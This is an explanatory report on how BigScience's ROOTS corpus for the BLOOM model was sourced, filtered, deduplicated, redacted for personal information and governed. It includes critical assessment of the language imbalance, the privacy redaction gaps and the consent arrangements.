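# The BigScience ROOTS Corpus: How BLOOM's Training Data Was Gathered, Governed and Documented

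## What ROOTS is and how its sources were gathered

ROOTS (Responsible Open-science Open-collaboration Text Sources) is a collection of about 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience, an open research workshop, built the corpus to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and released the model in July 2022. Such a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it, so how well it handles Yoruba or Vietnamese depends a good deal on how much text in that language its training data contains and on who wrote it.

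BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021, as Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues recount in *BigScience* (2022). Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, started the talks with the two French bodies behind Jean Zay, a public supercomputer with close to 2,700 graphics processors. They decided to train a model of around 100 billion parameters because private companies were training most such models without oversight from other researchers. The workshop opened in May 2021. Over 1,200 people eventually registered, though the organisers could trace contributions to the released work for only 365 of them. The ten proposed working groups grew to 30.

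According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023), four of those groups handled the data. Data Governance helped define the project's values and its approach to using and releasing data across borders. Data Sourcing and Preparation oversaw collection and curation, Privacy dealt with the risks to people who appear in the texts, and Legal Scholarship worked out which countries' laws applied.

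BigScience participants worked under a shared ethical charter. They drafted it in live meetings and written comments, then adopted the final version by questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for the debates. The charter commits members to inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility as values that matter for their own sake. Other values are means to these, and the community may replace them with better ones. For example, working across disciplines serves inclusivity, and a multilingual model serves diversity. The charter's "immediate goal" was to cover the world's 20 most spoken languages, and hundreds more were to be added later by working with native speakers.

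### Why a corpus needs documentation

According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), developers of large models usually take a huge web crawl, filter it automatically, and define "quality" as whatever raises the model's scores on later tests. The filters introduce their own biases. One project used a block list to remove pornography and also removed LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English. Another treated links from the forum site Reddit as a mark of quality, and models trained on the result were biased toward American views. Such faults are hard to find afterwards because the record of who wrote each text and where it came from has usually been lost.

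A record of sources lets people check some of this. Researchers can look for gaps, people who find themselves in the text know whom to complain to, and later users can tell what they may reuse. The record matters even more for multilingual corpora. Laurençon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when nobody on a team knows the languages, the data can differ greatly from what the team meant to collect.

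BigScience planned to describe its sources before collecting them. Akiki and colleagues write that governance would ideally have come first, then the search for sources, then preparation, then analysis. But the supercomputer's schedule set the deadline for the corpus, so the groups did as much of this work as they could in parallel, "with more or less success depending on the aspects".

### The catalogue

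The descriptions went into an online catalogue, which McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues present in *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (2022). Anyone could add an entry through a form based on almost 40 items of information that the data groups wanted. An entry could describe a primary source (a newspaper, a radio station, a website, a set of books), an existing language dataset, or an organisation that holds or promotes language material. Every entry recorded languages and places and had room for notes on dialect.

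Three fields bear on rights:

- **Custodian.** Submitters gave the name, type, location and contact details of the person or body that owns or manages the source, so that BigScience could work out which laws applied and ask permission for uses beyond the published licence.
- **Licence.** Submitters picked a licence from a list or pasted in the terms. If they could not find any, they gave their best judgement on whether modellers could train on the text while respecting the wishes of its creators and custodians. For an existing dataset they also recorded the licences of the material underneath, since a dataset's own licence sometimes contradicts them.
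- **Personal information.** Submitters estimated how likely the source was to contain each of three categories: general (names, addresses, dates of birth), numeric (phone numbers, medical record numbers, IP addresses) and sensitive (ethnic origin, religion, health, sex life). The default answer was yes. Anyone who answered no had to justify it, for instance on the ground that the text was fiction.

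To fill the catalogue, BigScience ran online hackathons from October to December 2021, each lasting one to six hours. Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages, co-organised the African one. Machine Learning Tokyo co-organised the one for Asian languages, and LatinX in AI the one for Latin American Spanish. Other sessions covered Basque, and English in different parts of the world.

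Only 41 people submitted anything, fewer than the organisers had hoped for. Eleven of them answered a survey. Six had added sources only for languages they spoke natively or at an advanced level, while three had covered nearly all of the project's languages, most of which they did not know. Eleven answers are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that the people who chose sources for a language did not always speak it.

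The entries were also least complete in the most important fields, so BigScience knew much more about where to find text than about what it was allowed to do with it. McMillan-Major and colleagues found that, of the 192 entries in the catalogue on 14 December 2021, 37% had no licensing information and 12.5% had no named custodian. More than half of the sources contained personal information, 13% contained none, and for about a third the answer was unclear or missing. Respondents said that they had struggled to find these details, which primary sources often do not publish.

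The list later grew to 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Le Scao and colleagues explain that the team started with eight of the world's largest languages, then followed the advice of language communities and expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic ones. After that, any group of three or more fluent speakers could add a language if they committed to selecting its sources and guiding its processing. Additions therefore depended on who volunteered, and Russian, Japanese and German were not included, despite the charter's promise about the 20 most spoken languages.

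### From a list of sources to text

The catalogue entries only described sources, so volunteers at another open hackathon uploaded the datasets and document collections they could obtain to Hugging Face's site. The team then split each one by language and put every document into the same format, with one field for the text and another for information tracing it to its origin. Separately, participants had collected Arabic resources in a repository called Masader.

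Websites needed a different method, which Laurençon and colleagues call pseudo-crawling. The team did not visit the sites. It pulled their pages out of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using 18 snapshots from 2020 and 2021. It worked like this:

1. The team drew up a list of domains. Of the 252 catalogue entries, 192 had a homepage, and participants proposed another 456 websites to widen the geographical spread. With duplicates removed, 614 domains remained.
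2. It searched Common Crawl's index for every page under those domains. Forty-eight domains had no match.
3. It downloaded just the matching records, using the position of each one in the archive files, and kept only HTML pages. Another 27 domains dropped out because they had none, which left 539.
4. It extracted the text. This meant deleting scripts, headers, footers, forms and any block with fewer than 64 characters, then rebuilding the line breaks that a reader would see in a browser.
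5. It removed menus and poor-quality pages, and finally discarded every domain with less than 2 megabytes of text left.

After the last step, 147 of the 539 domains remained, a little over a quarter. A size threshold disproportionately excludes small local sites, which were presumably part of what participants wanted to add.

The pseudo-crawl supplied about 39 gigabytes of text, or 2.4% of ROOTS, and three-quarters of that is Spanish. (The count by language adds up to 157 domains rather than 147, perhaps because some sites appear under two languages.) The pseudo-crawl made up a much larger share of the text in some languages, including 109 of the corpus's 236 megabytes of Swahili.

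The catalogue material, program code and pseudo-crawled sites together made up 517 datasets. The team had already checked the sources by hand to remove overlaps, dropping the pseudo-crawled copy of Wikipedia, for instance, because it had a better one. Cleaning, which the next section describes, emptied 32 of the datasets and left 485. The finished corpus has 498 components. Laurençon and colleagues do not explain the increase, but it matches the 13 languages in which the team later added text from OSCAR, a ready-made extract of Common Crawl.

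### Why the team added a web crawl after all

Using OSCAR seems at odds with the project's aims. In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite, Pai and colleagues (June 2022) listed the faults of starting from one very large web crawl: harmful selection biases, uneven coverage of languages, and a lack of transparency and accountability. Akiki and colleagues write that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model by doing little more than filtering OSCAR, but that this would have missed the project's goals of responsibility and inclusivity.

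Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for including Common Crawl data. First, BigScience wanted BLOOM to be a research object that others could compare with earlier models. Those models had relied heavily on Common Crawl, so leaving it out risked making the comparison invalid. Second, research on scaling had shown that the quantity of data strongly affects performance, and the team was missing about a third of the text it needed to make good use of its computing budget.

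OSCAR supplied 38% of the corpus, and the other 62% came from sources that participants had selected and documented. The shortage argument is hard to answer given the deadline. The comparability argument is weaker, because it would also justify putting Common Crawl into every future corpus. The ROOTS paper calls the use of Common Crawl a "point of tension" with the project's values of consent and privacy.

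Much of the text in the 62% also came from the open web. It includes WuDao, a web-based corpus that makes up a significant part of the Chinese data, as well as a general crawl of Catalan sites, a Common Crawl extract in Nepali and the whole pseudo-crawl. This part of ROOTS differs from the rest because a person picked and described each source.

### The code and its licence bug

The 62% also includes the program code. The team took most of it from a copy of GitHub, the main site for sharing software, hosted on Google's BigQuery service. They chose the same programming languages as AlphaCode, an earlier code-writing model, and removed exact duplicates and files of implausible length or composition. A bug in the processing pipeline then removed every file without a GPL licence.

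The GPL is a family of "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who publishes a modified version of the code to release it under the same licence. *A Study of Potential Code Borrowing and License Violations in Java Projects* (2020) found that 12.6% of the Java files it sampled from GitHub had some version of the GPL. If the copy on BigQuery had the same mix, which nobody has shown, the bug would have made the filter discard about seven in every eight Java files, including all those under permissive licences such as MIT and BSD, which allow almost any reuse.

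*The Stack* (2022), a later code collection, took the opposite approach and aimed to include only permissively licensed code. It also mistakenly counted several weaker copyleft licences as permissive at first, and later removed those files, which made up less than 0.5% of the Python data. The BigScience error had a far larger effect, because it meant that the code in ROOTS, about a tenth of the corpus, was a sample no one had intended to select.

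### Which languages the text is in

The table uses the sizes that Laurençon and colleagues report. The smaller shares and the shares for language groups were calculated by dividing these sizes by the total of about 1,614 gigabytes.

| Language or group | Size (GB) | Share of ROOTS |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485.0 | 30.03% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261.0 | 16.16% |
| French | 208.2 | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 175.1 | 10.85% |
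| 13 programming languages | 174.7 | 10.8% |
| Portuguese | 79.3 | 4.91% |
| Arabic | 74.9 | 4.6% |
| 13 South Asian languages | 71.3 | 4.4% |
| Vietnamese | 43.7 | 2.7% |
| Indonesian | 20.0 | 1.2% |
| Catalan | 17.8 | 1.1% |
| Basque | 2.4 | 0.15% |
| Traditional Chinese | 0.8 | 0.05% |
| 22 African languages | 0.43 | 0.027% |

The African languages in the last row make up nearly half of the 46 natural languages in ROOTS, but together they have about 0.43 gigabytes of text, or one byte in every 3,700 in the corpus. English has more than a thousand times as much, and Basque has over five times as much. Swahili accounts for more than half of the African-language text and Yoruba for another fifth, which leaves roughly 108 megabytes for the other 20 languages.

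Chi Tumbuka has the least text, at 170 kilobytes. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *BLOOM training languages inconsistencies*, a commenter estimated this at about 68,200 tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text), or around 2,500 sentences. The commenter guessed that more German or Japanese than that had probably slipped into the corpus by accident, and asked where to draw the line for a "training language". The question is a good one, because Chi Tumbuka and English each count as one of the 46 languages in the headline figure.

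OSCAR accounts for only a little of the gap. The team used OSCAR text only in the 13 languages where native speakers had set the filters, and none of them was African. Without any OSCAR text, though, the African share would rise only to about 0.04%. Volunteers did catalogue sources for these languages, and 29 of the 192 catalogue entries in December 2021, or 15%, covered the Niger-Congo group. But 13 of those 29 described organisations, and many of the actual texts were tiny. Hackathons can find digital text that already exists, but they cannot do much for languages that have hardly any. The list of sources has only Wikipedia for Chi Tumbuka and only the Bloom Library, an online collection of books, for Fon.

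By the project's own definition, this is not quite a failure of representativeness. McMillan-Major and colleagues define the aim within each language, as collecting text from the dialects and regions where people speak it, and they never promised equal volumes. On that measure the catalogue did fairly well for the big languages. It had 15 Spanish entries from Latin America and the Caribbean against 11 from Europe, and its English entries included Asia, Africa and Oceania. The effort also shows in the corpus for Spanish, where the pseudo-crawl supplied about a sixth of the text. The French entries leaned more towards Europe, with 13 from there and four from Africa.

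But the charter set the more ambitious goal of reducing "existing disparities in language", and a corpus in which 22 languages share 0.027% of the text mostly reproduces those disparities. Laurençon and colleagues concede much of this, writing that because they relied on medium to large sources of digitised text, the corpus "still over-represents privileged voices and language varieties". Jernite and colleagues say much the same about the varieties with the most digitised content. Both admissions concern who is represented within a language, but the table shows a larger imbalance between languages.

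## Cleaning the text and removing personal information

Most of the sources that volunteers had gathered contained some text that nobody wrote for a reader, such as scraps of page code, menus, spam, and pages stuffed with keywords to attract search engines. Le Scao and colleagues explain that BigScience defined high-quality text only as "written by humans for humans". The filters were not supposed to select text by subject or grammar, because the people who chose the sources had already decided what belonged in the corpus. That reasoning does not apply to OSCAR, because nobody had chosen its individual pages and the filters did all the selecting.

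### Cleaning the chosen sources one at a time

Each dataset outside OSCAR got its own sequence of small programs, which Laurençon and colleagues call functions. Cleaning functions delete part of a document, and filtering functions delete the whole document. Between them, the functions could:

- delete lines containing fragments of page code, such as curly brackets
- delete stock phrases from Wiktionary, such as requests for audio files
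- drop documents of fewer than 15 words, or below a set size in bytes
- delete any line of at least 15 characters that occurs ten or more times in a dataset
- drop repeated documents, matching them by exact text or by web address

Counting repeated lines is a way to find menus and advertisements without knowing their wording in advance. The wording differs from site to site, but the same lines appear on many pages of one site.

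Participants chose the functions with a visual tool, and native speakers advised on their languages. The tool showed how much text each function removed and marked the changes in sample documents, so participants could adjust the sequence and try again.

In one case, the first version of a sequence left only 7 megabytes of text from a pseudo-crawled site. The samples showed that it had deleted a large part of the articles along with the menus. The site had changed its web addresses between Common Crawl snapshots, so the archive held the same article under several addresses, and the function that deletes repeated lines treated the article's text as part of a template. The team added a first step that removed these duplicate pages, and the corrected sequence kept 134 megabytes. The team had to read samples to find the error because a site made up mostly of menus would shrink just as much.

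### Filtering OSCAR

The team processed all of OSCAR the same way. It first tidied the spacing and removed links, unprintable characters and extremely long "words". It then took eight measurements of every document and discarded any document that failed the cutoff for even one of them.

| Measurement | Discard if | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | too low | fragments with too little context to learn from |
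| Character repetition | too high | short and medium-length repetitions |
| Word repetition | too high | long passages repeated within a document |
| Share of special characters, including emojis | too high | page code and debris from crawling |
| Share of closed-class words | too low | machine-made keyword pages |
| Share of flagged words | too high | pornographic spam |
| Language-identification score | too low | text that is not clearly in the expected language |
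| Perplexity | too high | text that is not natural language |

Closed-class words are small grammatical words, such as "the", "of" and "because", that a language rarely adds to. Normal prose can't be written without them, but a page of search keywords has few. Laurençon and colleagues found that a low share of these words was one of the best signs that no human wrote a page.

Perplexity measures how badly a simple statistical model predicts a text. The team trained one such model per language on the openings of Wikipedia articles, so a high score can indicate gibberish, but also slang, dialect or poetry. Native speakers therefore set lenient cutoffs. The team also discarded few documents based on their language-identification score, because the software is less reliable for less-resourced languages.

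The character-repetition ratio is the share of a text's character runs that belong to the k most frequent ones, where k is the square root of the number of different runs, rounded down. For example, the text "ok_ok_good_ok", with underscores for spaces, contains 11 runs of three characters. Nine of these are different, with "ok_" and "_ok" occurring twice each and the other seven once. This makes k = 3, and the ratio is (2 + 2 + 1)/11, or about 0.45.

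The square root corrects for text length. Counting only the most frequent run would have made short texts look repetitive, since one run makes up a large share of a short text. Counting every run that occurs more than once would have made very long texts look repetitive, because almost any run recurs eventually.

Native speakers chose the length of the runs as well as the cutoffs for their language. The filters removed very different shares of the documents from one language to the next:

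| Language | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Basque | 5.2% |
| Indonesian | 10.4% |
| Portuguese | 12.6% |
| Urdu | 15.8% |
| Spanish | 16.9% |
| French | 17.0% |
| English | 17.2% |
| Arabic | 20.3% |
| Catalan | 21.1% |
| Vietnamese | 21.3% |
| Chinese | 23.1% |
| Hindi | 25.7% |
| Bengali | 48.8% |

Filtering removed nearly half of the Bengali documents, almost twice the share removed from the next most affected language. The speakers set each language's cutoffs separately, so these figures don't show whether Bengali web pages are worse or the Bengali cutoffs were stricter. The distinction matters because ROOTS has only 18.6 gigabytes of Bengali text.

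### What went on the flagged-word lists

Native speakers started from existing lists of offensive words and cut them down. Their instructions were to keep only words that people associate with pornography and systematically use in a sexual context, and to remove words with medical, scientific or everyday uses, all insults, and all words referring to race or sexual orientation.

BigScience wanted to avoid the mistake of the earlier block list, which removed LGBTQ+ text and African American English along with pornography. A word for a sexual orientation may be common in the titles of pornographic videos, but it is also common in news reports, advice forums and people's accounts of their own lives. A filter that counts the word cannot distinguish between these uses. The BigScience filter also used the share of flagged words in a document, so a single occurrence in a long page was not enough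 to remove it.

The filter removed about 1% of the documents in each language. The instructions are sensible, but their effect is unknown because Laurençon and colleagues give no figures on how much LGBTQ+ or dialect text the filter removed. The instructions also let racist abuse and other insults through by design, and even after filtering, the OSCAR text contained more flagged words than the catalogue text.

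### Duplicates and memorization

OSCAR already excluded exact duplicates, so BigScience looked for near-duplicates. It began with SimHash, which turns each document into a short string of bits so that similar documents get similar strings. The team treated documents as near-duplicates if their strings differed by at most four bits. This identified 0.7% of documents on average, with a range from 0.07% to 2.7%.

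SimHash largely ignores the order of the pieces in a text. Two long documents in the same language share many pieces, so SimHash can match them even when they are unrelated. The team found such false matches and stopped using SimHash to discard documents of more than 6,000 characters. For those, the team used a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text by what follows it. Copies of a passage end up next to each other in the index, which makes long shared passages easy to find.

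With this second method, the team found that 21.67% of the data was duplicated on average, ranging from 10.61% to 32.30%. That figure is a share of bytes, while the SimHash figure is a share of documents, so the two can't be compared directly. It is also unclear whether the 21.67% refers to all the OSCAR text or only to the long documents.

For the datasets outside OSCAR, the deduplication functions matched documents only by exact text or web address. The team later found that near-duplicates made up almost 32% of the program code, which probably made it less useful for training. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) found that removing near-duplicates more aggressively improved a code-writing model.

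Removing duplicates also helps protect privacy. Laurençon and colleagues cite research in which it reduced memorization, the tendency of a model to reproduce its training text word for word. If a phone number appears on 200 copies of the same page, a model trained on all of them has 200 chances to learn it. *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers have prompted trained models into producing email addresses, phone numbers and street addresses. Removing duplicates makes this less likely but still leaves one copy of the phone number in the corpus.

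### What the team redacted

To remove personal information itself, the team used regular expressions, which are formulas that describe the shape of a string. A simple one for email addresses might look for some letters or digits, an @ sign, more letters, a full stop and a short ending. The patterns covered four classes:

- **KEY:** phone numbers, credit card numbers, long hexadecimal codes and similar identifiers, but not years or simple numbers
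- **EMAIL:** email addresses
- **USER:** social media handles
- **IP_ADDRESS:** the numerical addresses of devices on the internet

None of the classes covers names or street addresses. Take an invented line from a web page:

> Amina Diallo, 14 Harbour Street, Leeds, 0113 496 0142, amina.diallo@example.org

If the patterns work as described, the line becomes:

> Amina Diallo, 14 Harbour Street, Leeds, KEY, EMAIL

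The cleaning removes Amina Diallo's phone number and email address but leaves her home address, including the house number, which counts as a simple number. A stranger could still use the text to find her home.

BigScience redacted personal information only in OSCAR. Laurençon and colleagues describe the redaction in their account of OSCAR, and Le Scao and colleagues confirm that the team applied it there because they judged that part of the corpus the greatest privacy risk, and that they accepted some false positives. The published code fits this account. BigScience's *data-preparation* (2022) has separate programs for OSCAR and the crowdsourced datasets, and the exhaustive list of functions for the crowdsourced datasets includes none that redacts personal information. Phone numbers and email addresses therefore remained in about a terabyte of ROOTS unless the makers of the original datasets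 had removed them.

There is a fair argument for leaving scientific articles and program code alone, because patterns that do little harm when they wrongly delete a few numbers from spam would damage these texts. Ben Allal and colleagues found that software version numbers often look like IP addresses. The argument doesn't work for the pseudo-crawl, whose pages came from the same archive as OSCAR's, in snapshots that cover the period when OSCAR's was taken. The same page could therefore appear in ROOTS twice, once with a phone number removed and once with it intact. The catalogue entries had also shown the team that the risk was not confined to OSCAR.

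### Muliwai, the tool the team dropped

BigScience had worked on something more ambitious. Muliwai (Hawaiian for "river") is a software library that looks for names as well as patterns, in principle in over 100 languages. It processes a sentence like this:

1. A neural network marks the words in the original sentence that look like names.
2. A translation model renders the sentence into another language, usually one with better tools, such as English.
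3. Muliwai checks whether the marked names survive the translation, and raises or lowers its confidence in each.
4. It looks for names in the translated sentence too, then translates back and matches the result with the original to decide which words to mark.

It also has patterns for ages, dates, street addresses and government identifiers such as licence plates. Some of these patterns use the surrounding words.

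Laurençon and colleagues give three reasons for not using Muliwai: the corpus was too big, they could not fully assess how the changes would affect the text as training material, and the supercomputer schedule left no time. The first and third reasons are plausible, since Muliwai needs several neural networks to process each sentence. Even a much simpler name finder is slow. *Redacting Personal Data (2026)* timed a redactor that only matches patterns at a median of 0.20 milliseconds and Presidio, a Microsoft tool that also recognises names, at 37.59 milliseconds, nearly 190 times as long.

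The second reason is about quality. A tool that replaced every name would remove those of authors, politicians and characters in novels along with those of private individuals, and nobody knew how that would affect BLOOM. Muliwai was also unfinished. Ontocord's *Muliwai* documentation warns that the library is for experimentation, not production use. It lists 14 languages tested by the developers, including every OSCAR language except English, so missing languages were probably not the main obstacle.

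### How well pattern-matching works

Subramani and colleagues, all four of whom also contributed to BLOOM, ran regular expressions and Presidio over C4, an English web corpus of about 365 million documents drawn from Common Crawl. They then took 200 random detections of each type from each method and checked them by hand. The percentages below are precision, the share of detections that were correct:

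| Type | Regular expressions | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 74.5% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 67.5% | 95.5% |
| IP address | 38.5% | 26.0% |
| International bank account number | 7.5% | 98.5% |
| Credit card number | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| US social security number | 0% | 0% |
| Name | not attempted | 52.0% |

Many of the false detections were book numbers, product codes and article numbers. Mistaking one type of identifier for another matters less for ROOTS, where one KEY class covers all long identifiers. If a pattern mistakes a phone number for a social security number, the number is still removed. But the patterns also remove book numbers, so the OSCAR text has probably lost many harmless numbers. BigScience wrote its own patterns, so its exact percentages would be different.

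The same study suggests roughly how many names a pattern-based method leaves behind. Presidio marked 1.44 billion strings in C4 as names, and if 52% of them were correct, C4 contains at least 750 million names, or about two per document. Many will belong to public figures. Others appear in lists. Of the 100 documents with the most detections, 31 were dumps of mobile numbers with their owners' full names, and eight were US voter lists with names and home addresses. ROOTS-style redaction would remove the numbers from such a voter list but leave the names and addresses.

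Precision does not measure how much a method misses. Measuring that requires labelling every piece of personal information in a sample, which Subramani and colleagues had not done. Ben Allal and colleagues, working in BigCode, a project modelled on BigScience, did this for 400 files of program code containing 214 email addresses and 99 IP addresses. Their patterns found over 90% of the email addresses and over 80% of the IP addresses, with similar precision. According to the documentation of BigCode's *pii-lib*, these patterns are adapted from BigScience's.

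BigCode's test is the closest thing to a test of the ROOTS redaction, but it probably makes the redaction look more accurate than it was. BigCode added checks to reduce false alarms, and its test used program code, which differs from web text. The team had also used patterns to help pick the 400 files, which favours files whose email addresses a pattern can find. It left names, usernames and passwords for later work.

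Later work shows that software can find names reasonably well with suitable training. *StarCoder (2023)*, also from BigCode, reports that a recogniser trained on hand-labelled code scored above 90% for names on a measure combining precision with the share found. In *Redacting Personal Data*, the three designs with a name recogniser caught all the personal information. The pattern-based redactor caught 88.9% and missed names it had not been given in advance, such as the referees on a résumé. It would probably catch less in a web crawl, because it had been given the name of the person whose document it was processing, which OSCAR's filters did not have.

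However, these results come from code and from documents about known people, while ROOTS needed a method for 46 languages. *PRvL (2025)* found that a name recogniser trained on English did poorly on Spanish. Patterns have a milder version of this problem because phone and bank account formats vary by country.

No one appears to have measured how much personal information remains in ROOTS. Laurençon and colleagues call their redaction "far from exhaustive" but give no figure. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems (2025)*, an audit of a much larger web-scraped dataset, suggests how this could be measured. It used detection tools on 0.1% of the data and checked the results by hand, but warns that such tools miss personal information that fits no pattern. For ROOTS, people would also have to read a random sample of the text in full, in each language, including text from the datasets that the team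 never redacted.

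## Consent and the rights of data owners

BigScience also wanted the people who wrote the texts, or who appear in them, to have a say in whether anyone trained a model on those texts. Removing personal details such as phone numbers protects people but doesn't give them that choice. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that the project's Data Governance group designed for this purpose. BigScience had built only part of it when training began.

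### Choosing the values

The group started by writing down its values. A co-lead went through the early planning documents in date order, highlighting the values that people had named and labelling those they had only implied. About ten people then discussed the labels at regular meetings, wrote definitions together and changed the names that did not fit. BigScience's *Data Governance*, an early web page for possible partners, lists five values. The published list has eight:

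| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Inclusion, representation and non-discrimination | Everyone has equal access to cultural resources and can use language technology without prejudice |
| Autonomy, consent and contestation | People and communities meaningfully control whether public resources include their language data |
| Privacy | People control who may see information that identifies them |
| Just rewards | People and communities share in the financial and social benefits of their language and data |
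| Licensing and attribution | People have legal control over their data and their work |
| Local knowledge | Local values come first in local decisions |
| Participation | The values change in response to feedback from those involved |
| Beneficence | All the other values are subject to "do no harm" |

The value of just rewards reflects a warning from participants, especially those with ties to Africa and South-East Asia, that others could exploit fully open data. The values of local knowledge and participation reflect a worry that a small group was choosing values for all the world's language users. The group looked for broader backing in human rights documents and found some, such as support for privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But human rights work has mostly dealt with what states owe individuals, and scholars dispute how universal its ideas are. The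 group therefore gave priority to local values and left the list open to revision.

The group later grew to more than 50 people, but newcomers learned the values when they joined, so the first ten or so members probably had the most influence on the values. Jernite and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite earlier work on the "first-mover advantage", the tendency of people who write a standard to protect their own interests first.

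The definition of consent also became looser. An early draft called for informed consent from the creators, collectors or controllers of data and from anyone it uniquely identified. The final wording, a right to "meaningfully control" inclusion, could also cover a right to object afterwards. A corpus as large as ROOTS has some chance of meeting this looser standard, but it would have had almost no chance of meeting the earlier one.

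### Who does what

The framework has six kinds of actor, and one organisation can play several of the roles.

| Actor | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights-holders | Decide whether to share their data | A social media user, a radio station |
| Data providers | Bring data into the system | The Internet Archive |
| Data hosts | Hold the data and control access to it | A national library |
| Data modelers | Train models on the data or study it | BigScience |
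| Data helpers | Advise on the law and on the interests of affected groups | Lawyers, advocacy groups |
| Data Stewardship Organization | Brings the others together to settle common rules | A new international body |

The hosts would be located around the world. A Kenyan host and a Kenyan writer are subject to the same laws, so they are more likely to agree on what counts as a legitimate request for removal. According to its early web page, BigScience was looking for partners in the United States, Japan, Kenya, France and Vietnam, and each host would serve its data for at least a year.

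Providers sign a binding agreement with hosts, and hosts sign another with modelers. Through "flow-down", each party passes on the restrictions it received and may add its own. Suppose a radio station supplies transcripts for research only, and the host adds a rule that users must log in. A modeler who wants the transcripts must accept both conditions and promise not to pass the data on.

Flow-down gets complicated when a host combines many sources. If one provider forbids commercial use and another wants modelers to commit to a statement of values, someone has to work out what a user of both datasets may do. The Data Stewardship Organization would sort licences into types and write rules for combining them. It would also offer a standard agreement to providers without lawyers, while others could keep their own terms, such as a Māori data sovereignty licence. It would not be a party to any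 of the agreements.

### Why removal depends on controlling copies

Contestation, the right to have one's data removed, works only if the host knows where the copies are. A host can delete a document from its own server, but not from the laptop of a researcher who downloaded it. BookCorpus is a well-known example of how hard it is to withdraw a dataset. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) report in *The ROOTS Search Tool* that the makers of BookCorpus collected books without their authors' permission and eventually took the collection down. Other people then built two new datasets to replicate it.

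Under the framework, modelers could not distribute the data, and might have to fetch a fresh version after a fixed period so that deleted documents were also removed from their copies. BigScience's *Information for Data Custodians*, an invitation to possible partners, is stricter and rules out direct downloads by individuals, because the project did not want to share data it could not track.

These rules make research harder to repeat, since two teams may receive different versions of the same dataset. In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite and colleagues reply that reproducible research does not require open data, because hosts can publish standard descriptions and visualisations and grant access for particular purposes. They add that using only freely shareable text would shut out communities that want to take part in research but keep control of their data. This is a good argument for controlled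 access, but such access depends on hosts that stay in operation for years.

### The draft agreement

BigScience's *Data Provider-Host Agreement*, which is also an appendix to the governance paper, turns part of the plan into a contract. The appendix version has the number 0.1. Its main terms are:

- The provider confirms that it has the right to share the data, and gives the host a worldwide, royalty-free licence.
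- The provider chooses how far the data may travel. It can forbid any release outside the agreement, allow release to users who promise not to pass the data on, or allow open publication under a licence such as Creative Commons.
- The provider can also limit the uses, for instance to projects that release their models openly.
- If either party learns of a suspected infringement of intellectual property, it tells the other, and use of the data stops until they resolve the problem.
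- The host makes "commercially reasonable efforts" to remove personal data before using the dataset, and to credit the provider.
- Neither party charges the other any fees.
- Either party can leave after giving reasons and 60 days' notice. Both then have 14 days to stop using the data, after which they delete it. This does not affect "Derived Work" that already exists, which includes trained models.

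The draft calls the licence "irrevocable" and "perpetual", which is hard to reconcile with the right to leave. One clause refers to a section on governing law, but the draft has no such section, a serious omission in a contract meant to work across borders. The ban on fees does little to give providers just rewards. Jernite and colleagues suggest that providers could at least receive analyses or cleaned versions of their data in return, but the standard terms do not include this. If a provider chooses open publication, nobody can track the copies, so removing the data later is nearly impossible.

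A larger problem is that the people who wrote the texts are often not parties to the agreement. Jernite and colleagues write that a host would have to remove a person's private information, or work in which they have commercial rights, if they asked for its removal and had not explicitly consented. The draft includes no procedure or deadline for such requests, so the person would have to rely on the law where the host is based.

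### What BigScience did before training

Le Scao and colleagues write that they could not "fully establish an international organization" in the short time before training. They did seek explicit permission from particular providers "whenever possible". Their examples are S2ORC, a corpus of scientific papers managed by the Allen Institute for AI, and the French newspaper *Le Monde*.

They do not report how many providers they asked, how many answered or how many refused, and BigScience does not appear to have published those figures elsewhere. The invitation to custodians describes the providers only as internet archives, private companies, non-profit organisations and national libraries. Without the figures, readers cannot tell whether the two examples were typical. The team often lacked the information it needed to ask, since many catalogue entries had no licensing details.

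Permission from the Allen Institute and *Le Monde* would not be consent from everyone concerned. The Allen Institute manages S2ORC, but other people wrote the papers in it. *Le Monde* can license its articles but cannot waive the privacy rights of the people in them.

The team also kept each source separate until the final stages of processing, so that it could trace documents to their origin and handle each source according to its own needs. This separation also made it easier to withdraw one provider's text later, or to release some components while holding others back.

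### Text whose writers nobody could ask

OSCAR had no provider who could give permission on the writers' behalf. Laurençon and colleagues write that with crawled data it is "next to impossible to identify individual contributors and ask for their consent". They have similar concerns about other existing datasets, notably the Chinese corpus WuDao. The difficulty is real for a general crawl of millions of pages, but it is a weaker excuse for the pseudo-crawl, because participants had picked those websites by name and could in principle have written to their owners.

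The law did not settle the question either. Laurençon and colleagues call the legal status of scraped datasets "extremely unclear in many jurisdictions". In the United States, fair use allows some copying without permission and generally protects academic researchers, but not every country recognises it, and it may not cover research in companies. Japan and the European Union had passed laws making it easier to mine text for research.

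An exception to copyright does not remove privacy duties. Jernite and colleagues explain that even when people have posted text publicly, the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, may require their consent for a specific purpose, and they can later withdraw that consent. Removing the author's name often does not make a text anonymous, because anyone can search for a distinctive passage and find who wrote it. Akiki and colleagues report that 30 legal scholars spent a week studying the rules in different countries for BigScience. Their work could guide the project, but it could not produce a single set of rules for a corpus with writers all over the world.

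### Participation by speakers and consent by writers

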